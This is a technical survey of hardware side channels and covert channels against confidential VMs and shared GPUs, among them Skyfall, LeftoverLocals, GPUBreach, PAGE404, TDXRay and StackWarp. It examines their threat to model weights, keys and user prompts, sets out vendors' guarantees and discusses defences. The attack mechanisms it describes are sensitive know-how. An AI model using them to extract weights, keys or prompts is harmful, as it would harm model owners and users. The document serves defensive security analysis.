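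The risk to model weights depends on what else runs in the VM. If the model server is the only program there, an attacker first has to get code into the VM. If the VM also runs plug-ins or user-submitted code, the guest's own mitigation keeps that code from sampling the model server's data.

### Skyfall and the VM that fails to start

Skyfall shows how a hypervisor can use the TSA leak to attack confidential VMs. A team from ETH Zurich and Google published it in November 2026.

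The target is the contents of the VM's registers. SEV, AMD's first feature for encrypting VMs, did not protect them (*AMD SEV-SNP*, 2026), so a hypervisor could read them whenever the VM stopped. The next version, SEV-ES, encrypted the saved register contents. SEV-SNP then added protection against tampering, so a VM that reads its private memory gets either the value it last wrote or an error.

These features protect the saved state in memory. But to start or resume a VM, the processor has to load that state and use it unencrypted, and some of it ends up in the L1 data cache. Two weaknesses together allowed the hypervisor to access it there.

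The first concerns microtags. Earlier TSA work used microtags derived from virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* shows that AMD processors also compute them from the physical addresses that some privileged instructions use and from addresses internal to the processor. An attacker-controlled virtual address can therefore share a microtag with a physical address that the attacker is not allowed to read. The core may then select the protected data, just as it may select another VM's data in TSA-L1.

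The second weakness is that the processor skips its usual cleanup when a VM fails to start. The Hacker News reports that a hypervisor can deliberately cause this failure. By the time the start fails, the processor has cached part of the VM's saved state, and the hypervisor can then infer that data through TSA.

The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, they modified the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real attacker could not make that change and still have the VM pass attestation. The researchers say a hypervisor could instead use SEV-Step, an existing technique, to advance a confidential VM in small steps until the key reaches the registers. The experiment shows that Skyfall can read a key from the registers, but catching the key there in an unmodified VM depends on combining Skyfall with SEV-Step.

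This result matters for encrypted model weights in designs where the CPU decrypts them, because a program in the confidential VM has to use the key, much as the test VM used its disk key. The saved registers are small, but they can easily hold a 256-bit key.

Skyfall can also read a VM's memory, but only to a very limited extent, so it threatens the keys much more than the weights. An attacker copying a large model from the registers would have to read the weights a few at a time as they passed through, and in most systems the GPU processes the weights.

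The team used the same weaknesses in two other attacks. One recovered decrypted microcode updates, and the other leaked data from System Management Mode, a privileged mode in which firmware runs hidden from the operating system. Neither the updates nor the leaked data contains a customer's weights. However, AMD distributes many of its security fixes as microcode, and reading the decrypted updates could help an attacker learn what they change and which flaws they leave unfixed.

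Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor, so an ordinary co-tenant cannot carry it out. A malicious hypervisor does not need Skyfall to attack an ordinary VM, because it can read the VM's memory directly.

AMD assigned the flaw the number CVE-2026-40671 and lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026, three months before the researchers published. It planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November and to fix its embedded chips later. Customers have to get the update from their server maker, so some machines may have remained exposed for a time after the attack became public.

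A cloud customer relies on the operator to install the fix, but the operator could also be the attacker. SEV-SNP lets the customer check. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, the processor derives its attestation key partly from the versions of its security-critical components, so a server with old versions should not be able to pass for an updated one. A key management service can therefore withhold the key that decrypts the weights until the attestation report shows a version with the fix. The customer has to set that minimum version, because an outdated server can still produce a genuine report.

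### Cleanup that misses a path

AMD's cleanup of the state that Skyfall exposed did not cover failed starts. These failures are rare in normal operation, so a missing cleanup step is easy to overlook, but an attacker who controls the hypervisor can cause them as often as necessary.

Linux developers nearly made the opposite mistake with AMD's division circuits, which can retain data from an earlier division until a harmless division replaces it. The ineffective patch that Oleksenko and colleagues tested placed this harmless division in error-handling code, so a program could regain control by an ordinary route with the old data still in place. The version that Linux adopted performs the division before the kernel returns to a program, and it passed their tests.

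A 2026 flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, shows that the same kind of omission can happen in software. It affects AMD-based servers that let customers run one VM inside another. Root.cz's *Chyba v KVM na procesorech AMD* reports that after one type of reset of the inner VM, KVM kept a pointer to an old table of address translations. An attacker with low privileges inside a guest could use that pointer to read and change the host's memory, including that of other VMs. The flaw scores 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and the recommended workaround until patched kernels were available was to turn off nested VMs. The attack needs no timing measurements, so it is far more useful to an ordinary co-tenant than Skyfall.

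In the TONTOU attack described earlier, an interrupt undoes a cleanup that has already run. A cleanup therefore has to cover later interrupts as well as unusual routes around it. AMD has since released its planned kernel patch, according to Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack*.

Designers could make such omissions less likely by having the processor clear the guest's leftover data every time the hypervisor regains control, whether the VM stopped normally, failed to start or never ran at all. The microreset version of fence.t follows a similar principle within a core, but it takes effect only when software executes it, and a malicious hypervisor would leave it out. For a confidential VM, the processor therefore has to perform the cleanup automatically.

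Testers would also have to include transitions that fail. In the VM-to-VM tests by Oleksenko and colleagues, the core passes through the host each time it switches between VMs, but the observer is always a VM. In their other tests, the observer is a VM or an ordinary program. Because the host is never the observer, their campaign could not have found Skyfall, even if their tool had supported confidential VMs. A suitable test would make VM starts fail at different stages and measure what the host can learn after each failure.

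## Whether GPU partitions and separate GPUs isolate tenants

The leaks described so far come from CPUs, which handle unencrypted weights only briefly, if at all. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CLOAKLM* that the serving program usually loads the weights into GPU memory once, when it starts, and keeps them there for as long as the model answers requests. They remain unencrypted there even with GPU confidential computing turned on, because that feature controls access to the memory but does not encrypt its contents.

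A provider can let tenants take turns on one GPU, give each one a MIG partition, or give each one a whole GPU in the same server. Each arrangement separates more of the hardware than the one before.

| Arrangement | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants still share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns on one GPU | Memory addresses | Compute units, registers, caches, memory chips |
| MIG partitions | Compute units, cache banks, a section of memory | The last-level TLB, and on some systems the page-migration hardware and the driver |
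| Separate GPUs | The whole GPU | Host memory, and sometimes links between GPUs |

### Leftover data on a shared GPU

Each program on a GPU has its own page tables, so it can't address another program's data in the main GPU memory. But each of the GPU's many compute units also has a small, fast store called local memory, typically 16 to 64 KB, where a program keeps data it needs several times in a row, such as a block of weights.

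Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) reported in *LeftoverLocals* that several GPUs did not clear local memory between programs, so the next program could read what the last one had left. The attacker needed no special privileges, timing measurements or transient execution.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the original disclosure of the flaw, reports tests on 11 devices from seven vendors. In each test, one program wrote known values to local memory and a second program looked for them. The values leaked on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and Google confirmed the flaw on some Imagination GPUs.

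The main demonstration used an AMD graphics card with about 5 MB of local memory in total, running an open model with 7 billion parameters. The attacker could recover about 2.5 MB of weights from each of the model's 33 layers, or about 80 MB per inference. This was less than 2 percent of the model, which takes up more than 4 GB at five bits per weight. An attacker might have collected other parts over many runs by catching the layers at different moments, but the researchers did not try this.

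The attacker could recognise the model from 80 MB of data and then download it. The input to the model's last layer is only about 4 KB and fitted into local memory, so the attacker could steal it, repeat the final calculation and reconstruct the model's answer. This step would fail against a proprietary model, because the last layer's weights take up about 128 MB and the attacker could not download them. The researchers had also replaced one of the serving software's calculation routines with a more typical one, so they did not attack the software exactly as users ran it.

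The vendors responded differently:

| Vendor | Response to LeftoverLocals |
|---|---|
| Apple | Fixed A17 and M3 chips; an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Released firmware that fixes some devices |
| Imagination | Released a fix in December 2023 |
| AMD | Has offered an optional clearing mode since May 2024 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Said their devices were not affected |
| Intel | Did not reply; two of its GPUs showed no leak |

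Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest that NVIDIA's GPUs may have been safe because earlier researchers had already found similar leaks on them.

AMD responded with a clearing mode that is off by default and that an administrator has to turn on, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The Linux version lets only one process use the GPU's compute hardware at a time and runs a small program between processes to erase local memory and registers, according to Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver*. AMD expects this to slow down servers that would otherwise run several processes at once. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* describes the same kind of optional mode as the remedy for another flaw, which let a program read pixel data left in the registers. A customer who shares an AMD GPU therefore has to ask whether the provider has turned the mode on.

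A third AMD flaw could have exposed far more of a model because it involved global memory, the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights. AMD's 2025 *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* states that its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear this memory, so a malicious process could read what an earlier process on the same GPU had left there. The Linux kernel has included a fix since version 6.10. AMD lists its Instinct accelerators, the cards it sells for large models, as unaffected, so the flaw mainly concerned graphics cards and processors with built-in graphics.

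NVIDIA's driver also overwrites GPU memory to remove old data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) found that the driver normally sends this work to the GPU's copy engine. When confidential computing is on, the driver instead uses a security processor on the GPU that accepts signed commands, so that an untrusted host cannot tamper with them. Protecting the commands does not show that the overwriting reaches every cache and register.

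Clearing values can also leave timing differences. On Apple's M4 Pro, where the CPU and GPU share memory, *Residual GPU Cache State on Apple M4 Pro* (2026) measured a penalty of 55.7 to 59.0 percent for CPU work that followed a GPU task using 512 MiB. The penalty was nearly the same for all seven ways of setting up the GPU's memory, so none of them worked as a cache flush. This kind of residual state could reveal that a large GPU task had just finished, but it does not contain the task's data.

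### Reading weights that are still in use

Clearing GPU memory protects a program's data only after the program releases that memory. When tenants take turns on a GPU, a running model's weights stay in memory during the other tenants' turns, and only the page tables stop those tenants from accessing them.

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) broke this protection in *GPUBreach* using Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of cells. They flipped bits in the attacker's own page tables, which gave an ordinary GPU program access to all of the GPU's memory. The program could then read another process's cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model. Serving software stores weights in large, regular blocks, which makes such a theft more useful. Jain and colleagues warn that an attacker could reconstruct the model from the raw memory contents alone.

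GPUBreach is therefore an exception to the pattern that co-tenants learn only about a model's activity. It does not rely on residual state, so a flush between turns would not stop it. But it does depend on the hardware. Lin and colleagues attacked an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory, with error correction turned off. They found two cloud providers that offered this GPU or a similar one with error correction off by default. Turning it on reduces speed by up to 10 percent and available memory by 6 percent.

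They did not test MIG, which NVIDIA offers mainly on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and they knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on HBM GPUs. Error correction may also protect less than it seemed to. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports that a later attack, GPUThor, caused exploitable bit flips even with error correction turned on.

### What MIG leaves undivided

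According to *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), each MIG partition has its own ports on the chip's internal network, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to the memory chips. Partitions do not share compute units either, so one tenant can inherit another's local memory only if the provider reassigns the partition.

The last-level TLB is an exception, because all partitions share it. Researchers discovered this by reverse-engineering the TLBs of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 GPUs, and used the shared TLB to build a covert channel between partitions. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes this work. It also reports a covert channel that carried 81 kilobits a second through the same kind of TLB, between programs running at the same time under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, another way of sharing a GPU.

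*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that partitions also slow each other down by displacing each other's translations in the shared TLB. Each entry has room for 16 translations but is often evicted before it is full. The paper proposes letting different address ranges share an entry, which improved performance by 30.2 percent on average. This would not be a security fix, because the partitions would still share the TLB.

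According to Nazaraliyev and colleagues, a recent study by Gu and others found that some information also leaks between the cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, which are instructions that make earlier memory accesses finish first.

### PAGE404 and the shared migration counters

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two further channels between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU in one module. The GPU can access the CPU's memory directly, but it accesses its own memory faster. Hardware counters therefore record how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB range of CPU memory. When a count reaches 256, the counter notifies the driver, which moves the 64 KB page that the GPU accessed last into GPU memory.

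The whole GPU has 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32, and MIG does not divide them between tenants. If one tenant uses many memory ranges, it takes over counters that another tenant was using and erases their counts. The second tenant can detect this because a page it has accessed often enough to be moved stays where it is. A Trojan can therefore send a 1 by displacing the receiver's counter and a 0 by doing nothing.

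With one set of counters, this channel carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5 percent errors. With two sets, it carried 15,500 bits a second, but errors rose to about 5 percent because the receiver's own page moves started to delay each other. If every error were a flipped bit, the capacity per symbol would be

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e),

where e is the error rate. That gives about 0.89 bits in the first case and 0.71 in the second, or roughly 7,500 and 11,000 useful bits a second. These are approximations, because the measured error rate also counts lost and extra bits. At either rate, a Trojan could send a 256-bit key in a few hundredths of a second.

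The second channel uses the NVIDIA driver. On the GH200, tenants with separate partitions work in containers that share this driver, and it moves pages more slowly when it is busy with another tenant's requests. A Trojan could use these delays to send 8,100 bits a second with a 4 percent error rate. But the message got through in only about half of the runs, because the Trojan could not fully control how busy the driver was.

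The same delays also leak information about a victim that does not cooperate. The researchers recorded the delays while a victim ran known programs, then trained classifiers to recognise the programs. The classifiers were right about 94 percent of the time for 25 GPU programs, 94 percent for 20 language models and 89 percent for 25 CPU benchmarks. Guessing would be right 4 or 5 percent of the time. A classifier trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's still recognised the language model 72 percent of the time.

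The result for CPU benchmarks is surprising because the victim does not need to use the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delay to a lock on a process's memory map, which the driver has to read before it moves a page. But they describe this lock as blocking the driver when threads of the same process change their memory, which does not fully explain how a victim in another process can delay the attacker's pages.

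The researchers used the counters themselves to identify which of ten GPU workloads was running, with about 94 percent accuracy. For this test, they changed the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory. A model that fits entirely into GPU memory would not use the counters in this way, although its start-up and other driver requests would still cause delays.

The researchers estimated how much text a model had processed by measuring the time between the start of its work and the burst of driver activity at the end. Their estimates were off by 4.6 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). They tested only one small model, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, on 20 prompts processed one at a time. A busy server processes many requests together, which would make the length of each one harder to estimate.

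Nearly all of this is contention, so a reset between turns cannot remove it. The counters also hold some residual state. The driver clears them when a process starts on an idle GPU, but not when a process exits. In one test, a program accessed a page 128 times and exited, then ran again and accessed it another 128 times. If another process kept the GPU in use between runs, the counts added up to 256 and the page moved. Nazaraliyev and colleagues think an attacker could use this to estimate how often a victim accessed a memory range, if the attacker had a page in the same 2 MB range. A more thorough reset could prevent that attack, but could not close the other two channels.

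NVIDIA does not consider these findings a security issue. It told the researchers that the leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast link between chips. The researchers reply that the attack does not need a shared link. Calling the leakage coarse is fair with respect to weights, because none of the side-channel attacks recovered any. The description is less accurate for the covert channels, which could carry a key almost instantly if a Trojan had access to it.

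The tests cover only the GH200. On other servers, providers can combine MIG with virtual GPUs that give each tenant a separate driver, but NVIDIA does not offer this on Arm systems such as the GH200. This combination should reduce contention in the driver, though Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that similar delays might then appear in the software that manages the virtual GPUs. They propose giving each partition its own group of counters, which would need new hardware.

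### Links between separate GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU does not share its compute units, TLBs or local memory with other tenants. In many servers, though, NVLink connects the GPUs so they can work on one large model together, and a program on one GPU may then be able to reach another GPU's memory and cache.

The 2024 survey describes a covert channel between two GPUs that used the L2 cache of one of them and carried 4 MB a second, more than 2,000 times the rate of the PAGE404 channels. At that rate, a Trojan could send a gigabyte in about four minutes, so it could leak weights as well as keys. *NVBleed* (2025) describes further covert and side channels through NVIDIA's multi-GPU interconnect. Nazaraliyev and colleagues point out that attacks that need to fill a link's bandwidth are becoming harder as links get faster. The GH200's link between CPU and GPU, for example, carries 900 GB a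 second.

*Spy in the GPU-box* suggests that operators monitor traffic on these links and access patterns in the L2 cache. An attack makes many small accesses to another GPU, so it would stand out more if ordinary programs moved their data in larger blocks. A simpler precaution is not to link different tenants' GPUs, though the GPUs would still share the server's main memory.

### A timing channel through host memory

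*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a channel that needs no link between the GPUs. The attacker rents one GPU and repeatedly times reads of its own buffer in host memory. These reads slow down when a victim on another GPU writes to host memory.

The slowdown depends mainly on how many different memory pages the victim touches. When the victim wrote 4 GB a second to a small region, the attacker measured almost no slowdown. Writing at the same rate across a large region delayed each read by about 80 nanoseconds. The delay grew with the region's size up to about 24 MiB, then levelled off.

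Song and colleagues trace this to address translation. An IOMMU translates the addresses a device uses for host memory and checks that the device may access them. It caches recent translations and looks up the others in tables in host memory. A victim that touches many pages causes many such lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads.

Several controls support this explanation:

- On the workstation used for these tests, each GPU had its own IOMMU with its own translation cache. The GPUs therefore could not have interfered with each other through a shared one.
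- Heavy computation on the victim's GPU and a flood of requests to the driver produced no comparable signal.
- When the researchers turned IOMMU translation off, the delay fell from at least 70 nanoseconds to about zero. When they turned it back on, the delay returned to 70.
- On a server with two memory controllers, a victim using the attacker's controller delayed reads by 336 nanoseconds. A victim using the other controller delayed them by 0.3.

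The last control is the most convincing, because the result was nearly the same when the researchers moved the attacker to the other controller. It shows that the two tenants have to share a memory controller. The evidence that table lookups are the exact cause is less direct, because turning off translation may change other parts of the path to memory, and the researchers could do this only on their own workstation.

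### What the host-memory channel reveals

Two cooperating programs could send data at 20 bits a second, so a 256-bit key would take about 13 seconds. The first test sent 512 bits without an error, and later tests had error rates of 1 to 2 percent. At 100 bits a second, about 9 percent of the bits were wrong because the receiver could take only about three measurements per bit. This channel is much slower than PAGE404, but the sender and receiver don't need to be on the same GPU.

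When the victim does not cooperate, the attacker measures how long each period of slow reads lasts. Longer answers take longer to generate, so the attacker can estimate an answer's length after practising on another run of the same model. In the main tests, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 would mean that the attacker ordered all the answers correctly by length.

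The same measurement can reveal whether the model refused a request, if its refusals are shorter than its answers. Song and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refusals and for answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | Rank correlation for length | Balanced accuracy for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 0.95–0.998 | 0.955 on the smallest; 0.65 and 0.82 in two of three runs on the largest |
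| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.959 | No better than chance in the one usable run |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.997 | No signal, because the model rarely refused |

The correlations count only the runs in which the attacker could tell where one request ended and the next began. The attacker could not do this in three of nine fresh victim processes, either because the normal read time drifted or because the attacker's program split single answers into several pieces. The researchers also set the answer lengths in advance. When the model ended its answers on its own, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. Requests had to be about two seconds apart, because those that overlapped or followed closely merged into one.

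Song and colleagues also admit that their method usually sorted answers into short, medium and long no better than a rough measure of how busy the victim was. The attacks that inferred answer length and refusals worked only when other programs were also using host memory heavily. The attacker can create that load, but the operator might notice it.

Even a perfect version of this attack would not expose the weights. The victims in these tests kept part of the model in host memory and streamed the weights to the GPU during each run, but those transfers had no clear effect on the attacker's reads. The signal came from the much smaller data that the GPU wrote back, so an attacker could use it to tell when the model was working and for how long. As with PAGE404, the signal is caused by contention, which no reset removes.

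### The production system that did not leak

Many serving systems keep all the weights in GPU memory and use host memory only for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text processed so far. Song and colleagues tested an unmodified system of this kind that used vLLM for serving and LMCache for caching. They tried four configurations, including 48 requests at once and a very small cache that forced constant writing.

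In all four configurations, the attacker could not tell whether the model was active. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reading from an active period ranks above one from an idle period, was between 0.495 and 0.497. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

The likely reason is that this system writes to host memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with long gaps between them. In separate tests with artificial traffic, Song and colleagues found no leak when writes averaged less than about 2 GB a second, and the signal grew stronger as writes became more continuous. A second serving system, SGLang, wrote about 6 GB a second almost without a break because it kept part of the weights in host memory. It leaked answer lengths with a correlation of 0.996, but it ran on a different server, so the comparison does not prove that the bursts made the difference.

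The floor of 2 GB a second comes from one series of tests on one machine, so it is not a general safety limit. On the workstation, the attacker detected the activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote less than 1 GB a second.

### Two defences against the host-memory channel

An operator can place tenants who do not trust each other on separate memory controllers. This reduced the delay from 336 to 0.3 nanoseconds, which is too small for an attacker to use. The server must have more than one memory controller, and the operator must be able to choose where each tenant's memory goes. The researchers did not measure how much this might slow programs down.

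Alternatively, the victim can make its memory use look the same whatever it is doing. In this test, the attacker tried to tell a task that touched a small memory region from one that touched a large region, and the victim padded the smaller task with extra writes. The attacker's balanced accuracy was 0.96 without padding, 0.70 with 64 MiB of padding, and 0.47 with 256 MiB, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell even though the attacker could retrain on data collected with the defence in place.

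However, the test hid only the size of the victim's memory region, while the attacks on length and refusals use the duration of the victim's activity. To hide duration too, the victim would probably have to keep writing between requests, which would use memory bandwidth all the time. Song and colleagues do not claim low overhead even for the version they tested. Separate controllers hide both size and duration, so they are the better choice where the hardware allows them.

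### Other accelerators

These studies tested only GPUs, so they provide no evidence about Google's TPUs or other chips built specifically for machine learning. Song and colleagues expect their channel to exist on any platform that translates device addresses through tables in host memory, and they showed that a program on the CPU could cause and detect the same delays. Their work is a good reason to test servers with other accelerators, but it does not establish that those servers leak.

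## What chip vendors guarantee and what they exclude

NVIDIA does not treat the PAGE404 channels as a security issue, whereas AMD gave Skyfall a vulnerability number and released a fix. Such decisions depend largely on the vendor's threat model. Vendors usually fix flaws that break their guarantees and leave customers to deal with other leaks. A company that puts model weights in a confidential VM therefore needs to know what the vendor guarantees and what it excludes.

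### Promises and exclusions

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode requires a confidential VM on the CPU, using a technology such as AMD SEV-SNP or Intel TDX. The vendors offer similar guarantees for all three technologies but differ in how they address physical attacks.

| | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | NVIDIA confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Encrypts the VM's memory and saved registers | Encrypts the VM's memory; a host that tries to read it gets a fixed pattern | Encrypts data on the link to the CPU and keeps the host out of protected GPU memory |
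| Integrity | The VM reads what it last wrote or gets an error | The VM gets an error if the host has overwritten its memory | Protects data on the link against changes |
| Attestation | Signed report on the VM's initial software and the firmware version | Signed report on the VM's initial software and the firmware version | Signed report that the GPU is genuine and in a trustworthy state |
| Side channels | Excludes host monitoring of caches and page accesses | Excludes microarchitectural side channels, but adds some defences | Restricts timers and profiling tools |
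| Physical access | Excluded | Excludes tampering with the memory bus | Covers taps on the link to the CPU; excludes opening the chip package |
| Availability | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes the side-channel exclusions for TDX and SEV-SNP. NVIDIA publishes only high-level overviews of its system, so the entries for its GPUs rely mainly on the threat model in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

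Descriptions of these products sometimes overstate the hardware's protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says that weights stay encrypted the entire time they are in GPU memory, but only access control protects them there.

Chip vendors don't guarantee availability, so the host may refuse to run a VM or stop it at any moment. This alone reveals no weights, but interrupting a VM can help an attacker get its data, as in Skyfall, where the host deliberately made a VM fail to start.

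### What TDXRay recovered from an encrypted VM

Hornetz and colleagues measured how much a malicious host can learn about a TDX VM through the side channels that Intel excludes. The host needs no physical access and no help from the VM.

Intel gives the host commands that temporarily block a VM's memory pages, partly so the host can move a running VM to another server. When the VM tries to access a blocked page, the processor stops the VM and reports to the host which page it tried to access. Each 4 KB page holds 64 cache lines, and Hornetz and colleagues found two ways to detect which of these lines the VM had used. They also found a way to detect when the VM accesses a particular line. The host can observe only the order in which the VM uses memory, not its contents. The method worked on all three generations of Intel server processors they tested.

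The first target was a version of AES encryption that looks up values in tables, at positions that depend on the key. The best attack method succeeded in all 1,000 runs and took 89 milliseconds on average. It recovered only four of the eight bits in the key's first byte, though the paper's abstract describes this as recovering the secret key. The other four bits stayed hidden because the table fills 16 cache lines and the attack reveals only which line was used. OpenSSL, the encryption library used in the test, turns this version of AES off by default.

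The second target was a language model's tokenizer, the program that divides a prompt into tokens and looks up a number for each one. The memory addresses it accesses depend on the text. Hornetz and colleagues attacked llama.cpp, a widely used program for running open models, and tried to recover each prompt after watching the VM process it once. The prompts were 500 ordinary questions and 500 invented personal profiles.

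| Result | Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of recovered questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with all credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with the US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The similarity score is

1 − d(P, P′) / max(|P|, |P′|),

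where P is the original prompt, P′ is the recovered one, and d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other. One wrong letter in an eight-letter word gives a score of 87.5 percent. For the questions, a second language model separated the prompt from other text in the attack's output. The profile results come from the raw output.

The attacker first has to find where the tokenizer stores its vocabulary. For Llama 3.2, this took about six hours, during which the attacker sent their own prompts. The locations stay valid until the program restarts. The attacker also has to know the vocabulary, which is usually public for models built on an open model. This form of the attack would not work against a company with a private vocabulary.

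The tests used a single-core VM and a small program that received prompts over a network. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once would probably be harder to monitor. But moving the model to a protected GPU would not help, because tokenization normally runs on the CPU.

TDXRay recovered no weights. This fits the general pattern for timing leaks, because the tokenizer's memory accesses depend on the user's text, not the weights.

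### Why AMD and Intel leave side channels out

Hornetz and colleagues sent their paper to AMD, although it concerns Intel processors. In its security bulletin *TDXRay* (12 May 2026), AMD describes all the side-channel techniques in the paper as "already known, documented, and out-of-scope behaviors". AMD sees no new vulnerability in its products and repeats its advice to use constant-time code.

On the same day, AMD gave the same answer and advice about the quality-of-service features that researchers had used to spy on SEV-SNP guests. These features cover memory bandwidth as well as the cache.

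Similarly, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) calls the attack "architecturally permitted observation" of shared resources and says that software inside the VM can prevent it by following Intel's guidance on side channels.

AMD's position is defensible for several reasons. The four techniques in TDXRay use Intel-specific features, as Hornetz and colleagues confirm, so the paper gave AMD nothing new to fix. AMD had also published the exclusion in advance, so customers can plan for it. A promise to close every side channel would be very hard to keep, because the host and the VM share caches and memory controllers, and the host has to manage the VM's memory. A program's developer, by contrast, knows which of its data is secret and can protect just that data.

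Intel's experience with single-stepping supports this caution. In a single-stepping attack, the host interrupts a VM after every instruction to record the VM's work much more precisely. Intel built a defence into TDX, and researchers broke it. Intel then improved the defence, but *TDXploit* predicted its behaviour and stepped through VMs with more than 99.99 percent accuracy, which was higher than without any defence. The defence still had some value because each step took about 3.7 milliseconds, slow enough for a VM to notice, according to Hornetz and colleagues.

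Some of these leaks have specific causes that only the vendor can remove, which weakens the vendors' position. Many confidential VMs never move between servers, but TDX has no setting to turn off the page-blocking commands for them. Two of the cache techniques work because the processor cannot hold two copies of a line that have the same physical address and different encryption keys. Hornetz and colleagues propose including the key's identifier when the cache looks up a line, which would remove that conflict. Such a setting and the new lookup would not close every side channel, but both would give a host less precise information about the VM. Both would require changes to Intel's firmware or hardware, and the researchers have not tested them.

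### Constant-time code in a model server

Whether a company can follow the constant-time advice depends on which secret it wants to protect.

AMD's advice is easiest to follow for encryption keys. Modern processors have instructions that perform AES without lookup tables, and Asad and Grunseid found these instructions in use for transfers to a confidential GPU. A company that uses a well-maintained encryption library can largely follow the advice for the key that protects its weights.

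The weights rarely affect which addresses a model server uses. But some programs skip zeros in the weights to save time, and this would reveal where the zeros are. A company can avoid that by using ordinary matrix multiplication, which takes longer.

Prompts are much harder to hide. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's lookup table with a data-oblivious map, which makes all lookups appear identical from outside. Each lookup took 52 to 369 times as long, but still only on the order of microseconds. If each token took an extra 5 microseconds, a 10,000-token prompt would take an extra 50 milliseconds, which is acceptable in most uses.

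The map stores each token in a fixed-length field, so shorter fields save memory but leave out long tokens. Of more than 100 million tokens from Wikipedia, 0.045 percent were too long for a 16-byte field and 10 percent were too long for an 8-byte field. Hornetz and colleagues measured the speed on a desktop processor outside a confidential VM, so the speed on a real server may differ.

Hornetz and colleagues expect that a similar attack could also recover a model's answers, which the server has to convert from tokens back into text. Servers also save work by reusing stored results when two prompts begin the same way and by stopping when an answer is complete. Strictly constant-time software could do neither, so it would have to continue every answer to the maximum length.

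Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and they would lose this main advantage if they had to use all of them to hide their choice. One model in Asad and Grunseid's tests has 228.7 billion parameters and uses about 6 billion at a time, so using all of them for every token would take up to 38 times as much arithmetic. The extra arithmetic matters mainly for models that run on the CPU, because the host cannot use TDXRay to watch these calculations on a GPU.

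AMD's advice is practical for keys and mostly unnecessary for weights. To protect prompts, a company can apply it to the tokenizer, but applying it throughout a large serving system would be very expensive. The advice also depends on the processor keeping data values secret. AMD promises this secrecy, but Transient Scheduler Attacks broke it.

Hornetz and colleagues suggest a less demanding precaution, in which the VM monitors itself. TDXRay causes many more page faults and cache misses than normal operation, and a confidential VM can count these events reliably. This would detect an attack but not prevent it, and operators would have to distinguish attacks from ordinary changes in load.

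### Four attacks on guarantees that AMD makes

Four attacks published in 2026 broke guarantees that AMD does make. They let a malicious host change a confidential VM's behaviour or read and write its memory, and AMD treated them as vulnerabilities.

AMD answered the earlier attacks, which only observe the stack engine, with its constant-time advice. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the stack engine to alter a confidential VM, through an undocumented setting that turns the engine on and off. The processor does not synchronise this change correctly between a core's two threads, so a hypervisor controlling one thread can move the stack pointer of the VM running on the other. The stack pointer marks where a program keeps its temporary data, and moving it makes the VM use the wrong data or jump to the wrong code.

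Zhang and colleagues recovered an RSA private key, logged in through OpenSSH without the password, and gained higher privileges inside the VM in two ways. A single faulty signature was enough to recover the RSA key, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026). AMD rated the flaw's severity at 4.6 out of 10 and described the attacker as someone with administrator rights on the server. SEV-SNP exists to protect VMs from that person, whom users of ordinary VMs already trust, so the score understates the risk to confidential VMs.

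The other three attacks, all from ETH Zurich, exploit the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces them to a design conflict. SEV-SNP depends on the Platform Security Processor (PSP), a small processor on the same chip, and the PSP relies on the network to deliver its reads and writes correctly. But the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) can both reconfigure the network, and SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted.

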